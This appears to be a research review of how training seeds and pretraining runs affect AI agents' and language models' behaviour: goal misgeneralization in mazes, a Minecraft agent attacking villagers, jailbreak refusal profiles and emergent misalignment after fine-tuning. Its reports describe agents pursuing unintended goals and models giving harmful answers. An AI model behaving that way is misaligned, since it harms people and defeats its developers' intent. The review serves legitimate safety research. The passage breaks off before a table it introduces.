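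In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined the maze result and found that in many trials the agent could not have chosen the red line because it could not see it. The game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, and in the largest mazes this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

They built a simpler maze, five squares by five, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents, in batches where only the seed differed, and tested them in over 10 million episodes. The seed determined the starting weights and the mazes the agent saw in training.

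Each agent faced the same 1,000 new mazes, with two objects in each. Its preference was the share of mazes in which it reached a given object first. Its competence was the average number of steps it took to reach either object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

An agent on its way to one object may step on the other by accident. To allow for this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated 80 per cent, not 100, as a full preference.

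In the first batch, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, and several competent agents had no preference. The agents looked fairly consistent on this test, but they split when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A shorter account of the study, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization*, describes two fully competent agents, named by their seeds. Agent-3016 went for the green line, and Agent-3472 went for the yellow gem.

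The proposed explanation is the way computers store colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and get the same reward.

| Choice offered | Bright in the red channel | Bright in the green channel | Result for the first 100 agents |
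|---|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Gem only | Most prefer the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Gem only | Both | Split |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only | All prefer the gem, and some lose competence |

An agent that relies on the red channel takes the gem in the green-line test because only the gem stands out in that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line had learned to use the green channel. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the line and the gem are equally bright in that channel, so something else, most likely shape, must settle the choice. The channel that an agent happened to learn may determine whether shape affects its choice.

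The textured backgrounds were not evenly coloured, which could have made one colour channel more useful than another. The researchers therefore trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the red-line and green-line results became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the new agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their preferences between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how they chose between a yellow gem and a red line, a weaker link than the researchers had expected.

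Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line shows only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had just one channel to learn from. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half the agents went for the line and half for the gem. Both objects are bright in the red channel, so a different choice of channel cannot account for the split, and the researchers say they cannot explain it.

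### One agent in 512

In the largest batch, 512 agents learned to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three color channels, so the agents could learn the task in more ways. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair. Agent-439, mentioned earlier, was the only capable agent in the batch that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

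With 1,000 mazes per pair, the standard error of a measured preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so Agent-439's preference is not due to chance variation in the test. But the researchers found it by searching 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and a search that wide is likely to find an agent that is unique in some respect. A single case also gives only a rough idea of how often the same training would produce another agent like it.

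The colour channels may explain Agent-439's behaviour. A yellow line is dark in the blue channel, so it disappears there against a black background. An agent that had learned to find the white line through the blue channel alone would detect the gem but no line. One test would be to put Agent-439 in a maze with only a yellow line, where it should wander if this guess is right.

Other outliers also seem to involve colour. Two agents did not prefer the white line they were trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored blue. Another was highly competent in every test but showed no colour preference in any of them. A fourth seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but these preferences were so weak that the researchers attributed the cycle to noise. In the red-line batch, one agent competently chose a blue line over a green one, although neither colour had marked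 the goal in training.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek doubt that such a simple maze is representative. The maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn anything as general as a shape, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape. In the shorter account, one of them happily agrees with a reviewer who said the work might be a "microscopic examination of something irrelevant".

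That is a fair criticism if the question is what larger agents will prefer, but the study is more useful as a warning about testing. The agents' competence did not indicate which object they would choose, and most of the disagreement seen in the green-line test did not appear in the red-line test.

### Villagers and tree trunks

VPT, a 250-million-parameter Minecraft agent from OpenAI, is a less artificial example. It learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, and then from reinforcement learning that rewarded progress towards a diamond pickaxe. It usually begins a game by walking to the nearest tree and chopping it. *Interpretability in Action* describes a test in which invisible barriers held a villager in brown clothes still under some leaves. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. The paper concludes that VPT mistook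 the villager for a tree trunk, and predicts that retraining it with other seeds could produce agents that behave differently in this situation.

*MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) tested a version of that prediction with 140 agents. All started from the same trained VPT model and were then trained to follow instructions, with the same settings and controlled differences in randomness. They were similarly capable on ordinary tasks, but in one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5 per cent of the time and another nearly 50 per cent.

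These two rates show how far apart agents can be, but not how the rest are distributed. Most could be close to 25 per cent, or they could form a peaceful group and a violent one. Comparing the highest and lowest measured rates in a large group also exaggerates the real differences between agents. If 140 identical agents each killed the villager 25 per cent of the time and played 100 episodes, their highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by about 23 percentage points by chance alone. Chance would typically produce a gap as wide as the one between these two agents if each agent played only about 25 episodes.

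Some of the 140 runs differed in every source of randomness, including starting weights and data, while others differed only in the last binary digit of a single starting weight. This tiny difference changed how the agents acted nearly as much as varying all the randomness did. Summers and Dinneen found a similar effect in image classifiers. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone could identify a safe seed by inspecting the starting weights.

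All 140 agents share one base model, so the experiment measures only the variation from the additional training. Agents that were also pretrained separately might differ more.

### Different goals or different perception?

If VPT mistakes a villager for a tree trunk, it seems odd to say that it has the goal of killing villagers. Its goal could still be to chop trees, as its developers intended. Similarly, the maze agents Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 may both be pursuing "the thing that looks like the goal" but detecting it in different ways.

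This doubt does not matter under one common definition. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well. This does not require a "desire" or any representation of the goal inside the network. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model could carry out the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour is consistent with a different task instead. Agents that reliably walk to a gem when their designer wanted them to walk to a line can meet both conditions, whatever the reason for their choice.

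Langosco and colleagues use a more formal test, which judges from an agent's path whether it is heading for some goal or following fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. In trials on artificial paths through a grid, the test gave a path to the wrong place a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, and a path that mostly wandered about 7 per cent. The test distinguishes a wrong goal from incompetence, but not from misperception, because an agent that walks efficiently to an object it has misidentified will also pass.

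Consistent choices are another sign of a goal. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents (4.8 million parameters each) to reach objects of various colours and shapes, some of them with one goal and then another. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects. For each agent they gave every object *A* a score *s(A)* and assumed that

*probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))*

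Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted the agents' more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting. They would not have done so if the agents had chosen erratically, or had preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The agents' choices outside training therefore had a stable order, although nothing in training required one. This does not rule out a perceptual explanation either, because an agent that goes for whatever looks most like its training goal would also rank objects consistently.

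Brown and Young used only one seed for each training sequence, so they could not measure how much the seed matters. But they predicted agents' preferences fairly well from the training sequence alone, using 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents. Any effect of the seed would count as error in those predictions, so it cannot have been large enough to hide the effect of the training sequence. This is compatible with the maze study, because Brown and Young's agents trained on different goals, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek held the goal fixed within each batch.

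The word "goal" may also make an agent sound more unified than it is. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a piece of cheese appeared at random within a region in the upper right corner during training. The agent still headed for the corner in new mazes unless that region had been quite large. But reaching the corner would not have been enough in training, because the agent still had to find the cheese there. It must have learned at least two tendencies, one that took it towards the corner and another that took over near the cheese. Two runs could have the same tendencies in different strengths without either having a goal that the other lacks.

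A test that separates goals from perception should make objects easier to tell apart without changing what the agent gains from reaching them. In Minecraft, researchers could dress the villager in bright colours and remove the leaves. If the violent agents then stopped killing, the original difference was probably in perception. If they kept killing at different rates, misperception would be a poor explanation. In the maze, researchers could offer Agent-3472 only a green line. If it walked straight to the line, it can see green lines and prefers yellow gems. If it wandered, it had not really been choosing between the line and the gem.

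A second approach is to test whether the network distinguishes the villager from a tree trunk. VPT often gives attacking a probability above 99.99 per cent when it faces a real tree. *Interpretability in Action* blocked every attack with a probability below 99 per cent. VPT then left the villager alone and still chopped a tree, although it later got stuck trying to dig and could not finish its task. The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that the network did not treat the villager and the trunk as exactly the same. *MultiSTEVE-1s* also found that agents can differ substantially in how strongly they attend to the same important moment in a game, which could reflect a difference in perception, priorities or both.

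Misperception is a less natural explanation for one of Shah and colleagues' examples. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they replaced the partner with one that always went in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more reward. It could see both the partner and the reward. It may never have learned to use the reward as a warning, but it did not confuse one object with another. The example did not compare seeds, so it does not show that the seed affects such behaviour.

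*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the examples available at the time conclusively showed only behaviour that looks like a wrong goal. It adds that the difference between appearing to have a wrong goal and having one may not matter, because a sufficiently capable system that acts this way is misaligned in practice. That is right about the harm one model can do, since the villager dies whether or not the agent recognized it. The argument is less convincing for predicting what larger models will do. Better perception should make misidentified villagers rarer, but it would not by itself correct an agent that recognizes a villager and attacks anyway. The maze and Minecraft studies show that chance can determine which cues control an agent's behaviour, but they have not yet shown that the seed can give different priorities to two agents that recognize the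 same things. The *MultiSTEVE-1s* agents are public, so other researchers could look for this by running the villager tests on the most and least violent of them.

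## How much of a language model's behaviour belongs to its pretraining run?

Like the Minecraft agents, McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs all started from a single pretrained model, so neither experiment could measure what a second pretraining run would change. This matters because a developer usually pretrains one base model and then post-trains it several times. If a disposition comes mainly from the pretraining run, every version will share it, whatever the post-training seed. To test this, researchers need several complete pretraining runs on the same data, and few groups have paid for them.

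### Gender bias in 25 copies of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained the standard-size BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They then tested the copies for gender bias by having them read sentences that mention someone's occupation and decide whether a pronoun refers to that person. The bias score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between how strongly the model links each occupation to men or women and the real proportions in US employment statistics. A score of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the model's answers follow the statistics perfectly.

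Running this test on BERT requires a small classifier on top, and the researchers trained five classifiers for each copy of BERT, using different seeds. Accuracy barely varied, at 62.6 per cent with a spread of 1.2 points, but the bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each pretraining run to check whether the classifiers were responsible. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. If pretraining had made no difference, each average would have been the mean of five random draws from one pool of scores, and the standard deviation would have been about 0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining.

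The classifier seeds could have little effect by comparison, though, because training the classifier left BERT's own weights unchanged. When the researchers continued pretraining the whole network of each copy on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped, the average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The treated copies still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the untreated ones, so someone who compared one treated copy with an untreated copy from another run could easily have concluded that the treatment did nothing.

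### Do runs grow more alike?

Unlike BERT, which fills in missing words, Pythia is an open family of language models that write text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters, and in both the loss had spiked during training.

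The runs agreed less on individual answers. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a four-choice test where chance agreement is 25 per cent, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions.

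Scores on gender-bias tests varied widely here too, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are too small or too poorly made to be reliable. Their suspicion is reasonable, since Jordan showed that equally good models can get different scores on a finite test, but it explains the BERT result less convincingly. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers on each of five copies, and two copies averaged 0.37 and 0.57. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.009) even after allowing for the small number of occupations. However, they chose one of the two because it stood out, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence.

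Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the models' full predictions. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If two models give token *s* the probabilities *p(s)* and *q(s)*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is a sum over all tokens:

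*KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × log [p(s) / q(s)]*

It is zero when the predictions are identical. The researchers averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases:

- Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, so the models hardly differ.
- Until about step 256, they quickly become more alike as they all learn how common each token is.
- Until about step 2,000, they move apart. They are starting to use context, and each does so in its own way, although all of them are getting better at predicting text.
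- After that they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster. The smallest models finish about as far apart as they started.

The largest model in this study had 410 million parameters, so the results don't establish that very large models would all end up the same. Agreement between runs also varied by token. Predictions of rare tokens ended further apart than they had been before training, and predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives stayed more variable than those of words like "the". A disposition that appears only in unusual situations could therefore keep differing between runs even as average agreement improves.

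### 150 models trained to refuse

None of these models had learned to refuse requests. Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, an open collection of language models that covers 25 *data recipes*. A data recipe is a pretraining corpus and the way it was filtered and mixed, so it is only one part of a full training recipe. For each data recipe, DataDecide has three pretraining runs of a one-billion-parameter model that differ only in their seed. Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training, including the same safety examples, using two post-training seeds for each, which produced 150 models.

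They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, more than nine million responses in all. A language model called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its responses that are not refusals, and its *profile* is the list of all 3,212 failure rates.

Two models with the same average failure rate can have very different profiles. The researchers compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 when two models' failure rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt.

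Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. To correct for this, the researchers first measured how well each model agrees with itself. They split its 20 responses per prompt into two halves and computed the correlation *h* between the two resulting profiles. Each half has only ten responses per prompt, so a standard formula converts *h* into the reliability of the full set:

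*reliability = 2h / (1 + h)*

They then divided the correlation *r* between models A and B by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

*corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)*

In one group of 12 models, for example, pairs built on the same base model had an average correlation of 0.930, and the models' reliabilities were about 0.945. Correcting for reliability raises the correlation to about 0.984. To check this, the researchers post-trained the 12 models again with the same seeds. The new copies had an average corrected correlation of 0.9999 with the originals, as expected if repeating the post-training changes almost nothing.

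### Which prompts a model fails on

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither a data recipe nor a pretraining run | 0.779 |

A new post-training seed hardly changed which prompts a model failed on. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation between models' failures by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 data recipes, and it held when Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on one recipe with different safety examples.

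Much of the 0.811 correlation arises because some prompts are harder to refuse than others for almost any model. For 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could estimate how each model did on groups of related prompts and subtract this shared part. Different runs of the same data recipe then correlated at only about 0.42, while models with the same base model still agreed closely.

Data may matter more in general than the small effect of the data recipe suggests, because the 25 recipes come from only five families of source data, and many differ only in how strictly their makers filtered the same web text. The most unusual recipe kept only the 3 per cent of documents that a classifier scored highest for educational content. Its models had an average correlation of 0.794 between runs, but only 0.647 with models from other recipes. For this recipe, changing the data mattered almost as much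 as changing the run.

When a model failed on a prompt at least nine times in ten, another model with the same base model did so too in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for a model from another pretraining run of the same data recipe. The researchers also sorted some of the prompts into 91 groups and identified the group on which each model did worst. This group was the same in 67 per cent of pairs with a shared base model, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from different runs. A developer who fixes the weaknesses found in one model may therefore find others after pretraining again.

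The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. For each of the 75 base models, the researchers took the version post-trained with one seed and looked for its closest match among the 75 versions post-trained with the other. The closest match came from the same base model every time, and 98 per cent of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. When they tried to identify the data recipe of a run left out of the reference profiles, they succeeded in only 24 of 50 attempts, compared with the 2 expected from guessing.

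A model's *refusal direction* is the difference between its average internal activity on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. A single number measures how far the model's activity on a given prompt lies along that direction. The researchers paired models from different runs and, for each prompt, replaced this number in one model with the other model's value. This closed about 49 per cent of the gap between their profiles' agreement and the agreement seen between models with the same base. When the researchers assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the profiles moved apart. The two runs therefore seem to differ partly in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, and not only in ways spread across the whole network. The experiment covered 12 pairings within one data recipe.

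WildGuard's many mistakes could have distorted all of these comparisons. It labelled 52.8 per cent of responses as failures, but two of the authors checked a sample by hand and estimated the true figure at 27.8 per cent. Nearly all of the errors were refusals that WildGuard had counted as failures. Models with the same base model often write almost identical responses, so WildGuard may make the same mistake on each and exaggerate how alike the models are.

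To test for this, the two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. Using their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models with the same base than for models from different runs (95 per cent interval 0.036 to 0.294). Using the judge's labels for the same responses, the difference was 0.203. Neither figure includes the correction for sampling noise. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the judge, but its size is uncertain because the check involved only two base models.

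### How often a model fails

The correlations do not depend on how often a model fails overall. If one model's failure rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's on every prompt, their profiles still correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the average failure rate separately. They corrected it for the judge's errors, then divided its variance among three sources.

| Source | Share of variance | 95 per cent interval |
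|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Base model within a data recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The data recipe has little influence on which prompts a model fails on, but it may have the most influence on how often the model fails. This is uncertain because the intervals are very wide and the ranking of influences depends on the judge. With a second automatic judge, the base model accounted for 49 per cent of the variance and the data recipe for 23. The researchers draw a firm conclusion about the ranking only for harmless prompts, which a model ought to answer. On those prompts, the base model accounted for 72 per cent of the variance and the data recipe for 12.

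Once a developer has chosen the data, only the last two rows of the table depend on chance. Together they make up about half of the variance, and the pretraining run contributes more than 60 per cent of that half.

The absolute differences were moderate. With the judge's errors corrected, the 150 models failed on 21 to 36 per cent of responses. No run refused almost everything or almost nothing, as might happen if runs split into a good group and a bad one. But three runs per data recipe are usually too few to reveal a kind of failure that occurs in one run out of 50.

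Even moderate differences can reverse a comparison. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two data recipes produces models that fail less often, and trains one model on each. Chang and colleagues compared the result of every such test with the averages over all six models per recipe. The single models gave the opposite order in 23.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Each single model also counts towards its own recipe's average, so agreement is a little more likely than it would be with fresh models.

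Reversals are so common because the error in measuring a data recipe with a single model is about as large as the differences a developer hopes to detect. One model's failure rate, as the judge scores it, estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, while the standard deviation among the 25 data recipes' averages is 3.5 points. If the developer pretrains three base models on a recipe and post-trains each of them once, the standard error falls to 1.99 points. Extra post-training seeds on a single base model would help less. The split of the variance implies that even an unlimited number would leave an error of about 2.7 points, because all of those models would share whatever was unusual about their base.

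### Repeating a run from its own seed

The two same-seed reruns mentioned earlier show how closely a repeated run matches the original. Models built on the original and the reruns had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models with the same base.

Even this small gain may be partly due to chance. Chang and colleagues' interval for it accounts for variation between prompts but not between runs, and the values for the three pairs of runs with different seeds ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. On harmless prompts, the reruns were less alike (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851).

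Two more runs separated the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. Each took its starting weights from one released run and its data order from another. Pairs that shared only the starting weights and pairs that shared only the data order both correlated at 0.822, while pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823.

The cause is rounding, which a seed does not control. In a short test of three runs with the same seed, starting weights and code, nearly every block of weights differed after a single step. The differences grew over a full rerun, which ended with weights 94 per cent as far from the original run's as those of a run with a different seed. The models in the top row of the table therefore share one particular run, not just its seed.

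### Why earlier work on BERT pointed the other way

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021). They pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times on each of three tasks. On MNLI, the sentence-pair task that McCoy and colleagues used, two standard-size models from the same pretraining run but with different fine-tuning seeds disagreed on 8.5 per cent of the items. When the pretraining runs also differed, disagreement rose only to 10.6 per cent. Across tasks, fine-tuning seeds caused two to eight times as much variance as pretraining seeds.

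One possible explanation is that Zhong and colleagues used familiar test data, whereas jailbreak prompts are unusual by design. Among the MultiBERTs, a different pretraining run raised disagreement from 6.4 to 9.9 per cent on MNLI, and from 11.7 to 18.1 per cent on the HANS sentences where shortcuts give the wrong answer. The pretraining run and the fine-tuning seed both mattered more on the unfamiliar HANS sentences. But pretraining added about 35 per cent of the total disagreement in both cases, so unfamiliar data cannot be the whole explanation.

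The later training also left less to chance in Chang and colleagues' study than in the MNLI experiment. To learn MNLI, BERT needs a new classifier, and the fine-tuning seed sets both the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the examples. Chang and colleagues' post-training added no new weights, and its seed changed only the order of the examples. The gender-bias test fits this account, since the later training there could not alter BERT and pretraining had the larger effect.

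The studies also measured behaviour differently. Zhong and colleagues compared single answers, so a tiny change can switch a model that slightly favours "yes" to "no", and this counts as a full disagreement. The same change would hardly move a failure rate averaged over 20 responses. Both differences probably contribute, but none of the three studies separates their effects.

If the kind of post-training matters this much, the 0.984 figure may not hold for other kinds. Chang and colleagues used methods in which the model first imitates good responses and then learns from pairs of better and worse ones. They did not test reinforcement learning, and in Feng and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, even rounding greatly changed how often a model admitted failure. The behaviour of a modern model that finishes with a long stage of reinforcement learning might depend much more on its post-training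 run. Fine-tuning seeds can also change how harmful a model is overall, even when the training data are harmless.

Later training can also reveal hidden differences between base models. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that split one pretraining run into several branches near its end. Each branch trained on a different kind of text, such as mathematics or safety material, for about 1 per cent of the run, and all then received identical post-training. Chang and colleagues report that the branches refused alike after the first stage of post-training but differently after the second. These branches differed in their data, but two runs of one recipe, which differ only by chance, could also diverge at the second stage, and testing them after the first would miss it.

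### Would larger models agree more?

Some evidence suggests that which pretraining run a model comes from matters less as models grow. Runs of larger Pythia models reconverge faster. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on MNLI, the variance from pretraining seeds fell from 0.017 in the smallest BERT to 0.007 in the largest, while the variance from fine-tuning seeds rose from 0.036 to 0.043.

The refusal study gives only weak support for such a trend. Chang and colleagues repeated their comparison on one data recipe at smaller sizes. The gap between models that shared a base model and models from different runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. With three pretraining runs at each size, the drop at one billion could be the start of a decline or just a difference between particular runs. Each additional pretraining run at one billion parameters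 took them about 745 GPU-hours, and the compute needed rises steeply for larger models.

A larger model may also refuse far more reliably than these did, in which case its profile would be mostly zeros. A developer would then want to know whether another run shares the few exceptions, which is hard to predict from correlations among small models that fail on a quarter of their responses.

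## How much can a fine-tuning seed change bias, harmfulness or misalignment?

Most people who adapt a language model fine-tune a finished one on their own examples, so any chance variation between their versions comes from fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues found that changing the fine-tuning seed hardly changed which jailbreaks worked on a model, but their seed controlled only the order of the examples. Many developers instead use LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Some of the added weights start at random values, which gives the seed a second way to affect the result.

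### Harmful answers after harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this effect depends on the seed. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 1B-parameter Llama model and a 7B-parameter Mistral model on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds, saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They then gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that a checkpoint fulfilled, according to a judge model.

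Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

Part of this gap is test noise, because the models sampled their answers at random. If all five models had the same true fulfilment rate of 78 per cent, that noise would have given each score a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and the five scores would typically have spanned 4.6 points or less. The actual span was 9 points, but it was the widest among 20 combinations of model, data and training length. The seed probably changed how harmful the models were, though by less than 9 points.

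The training data mattered far more than the seed. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, it ended up only slightly more harmful than the original model. A single seed would probably have revealed the effect of the training data. Smaller effects were less certain. The Llama models were more harmful on average when they sampled words more freely, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one seed might have reached a different conclusion.

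### When the direction depends on the seed

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) found that fine-tuning meant to change a model's style also changed its bias. Han fine-tuned a model with 27 billion parameters on 519 answers rewritten to be short and free of lists. The bias test had 8,139 questions about members of social groups, each with too little information to answer, so the correct reply was always "unknown". The share of stereotyped replies rose with all three seeds, by 0.57, 0.66 and 1.24 percentage points, so the largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest.

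One model's score differed by only 0.013 points between two runs of the test, so the test was repeatable. But the questions came from just 264 templates, and questions from the same template share their wording. Once Han accounted for this, only the largest of the three increases was clearly above zero.

Han also trained on three other versions of the answers, again with three seeds each. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model named a person instead of replying "unknown".

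| Training answers | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original long answers | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Original answers cut short | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Short answers in the new style | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Short answers that keep doubts and questions | −0.6 | +1.7 | −2.5 |

The first three recipes gave fairly consistent results across seeds, and the long answers and the new style had opposite effects with every seed. The last recipe gave inconsistent results. A developer who used only the second seed would have concluded that it makes the model guess more, while the results from the first and third seeds suggest the opposite. Han built this recipe to find out which feature of the answers caused the change, but the results varied too much to tell. The amount of variation between seeds in one recipe may therefore be a poor guide to the variation in another, even when the two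 differ only in how someone edited 519 answers.

Han separated the model's readiness to guess from the bias in its guesses. If *A* is the share of questions where the model names a person, and *L* is the share of those replies that fit the stereotype, then the overall share of stereotyped replies is *S = A × L*. The change from the original model (0) to the fine-tuned one (1) is exactly

*S₁ − S₀ = L₀ × (A₁ − A₀) + A₁ × (L₁ − L₀)*

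The original model guessed on 18.6 per cent of questions, and about 86 per cent of its guesses fitted the stereotype. With the second seed of the unsteady recipe, guessing rose by 1.71 points, which on its own adds 0.86 × 1.71, or 1.47 points, of stereotyped replies. Across the three seeds, changes in how often the model guessed shifted stereotyped replies by −0.55, +1.47 and −2.17 points, while changes in the share of guesses that fitted the stereotype added between 0.09 and 0.27 points. The seed therefore mainly changed how readily the model guessed. Han warns that this does not show that the model's underlying preferences stayed the same, because each fine-tuned model guessed on a different set of questions.

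### Steady and unsteady traits in one model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a Qwen model to reason in Greek. The model has 36 billion parameters, of which it uses about 4 billion for each token. After weeks of comparing data and recipes, they retrained one configuration twice with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on Greek reasoning questions. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or recipe.

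Some other traits varied little between runs. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. The length is better evidence of stability, because the share of reasoning in Greek was already so high that it had almost no room to rise. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format was 3 per cent in one run and 41 per cent in another, so behaviour was not always steadier than accuracy.

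Some of the lost accuracy also looks more like a change in disposition than in skill. One part of the test asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model identified as true from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent, because the model had started to call them unknown. Its accuracy on false and unknown statements did not change. As in Han's study, the seed seems to have changed the model's threshold for committing to an answer.

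With this much variation, comparing two recipes takes many runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the recipes' averages, a standard test at the 5 per cent level will detect the difference 90 per cent of the time when each recipe has about

*n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²*

runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points. They would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. Even these numbers are rough, because with three runs the 95 per cent interval for σ stretches from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

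### Emergent misalignment across seeds

In these studies, the seed changed the size of fairly mild side effects. A more severe side effect is *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

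*Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a post by two of the researchers who discovered the effect, reports that fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time. It warns that the size of the effect varies between models that differ only in their training seed, and recommends training at least a couple of models for every setup. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) plots three seeds for each GPT-4o fine-tune. Training on bad advice in various fields produced misalignment, while training on good advice in the same fields did not.

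In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, and planned two seeds for each. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured the effect as the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's, so a positive number means the insecure code lowered alignment.

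Two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, three with only one seed, and six with neither. The remaining model had no data for its second seed and showed no effect with its first. The table gives the effects for the five models with at least one significant result and for one of the six with none. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two kinds of code had the same effect.

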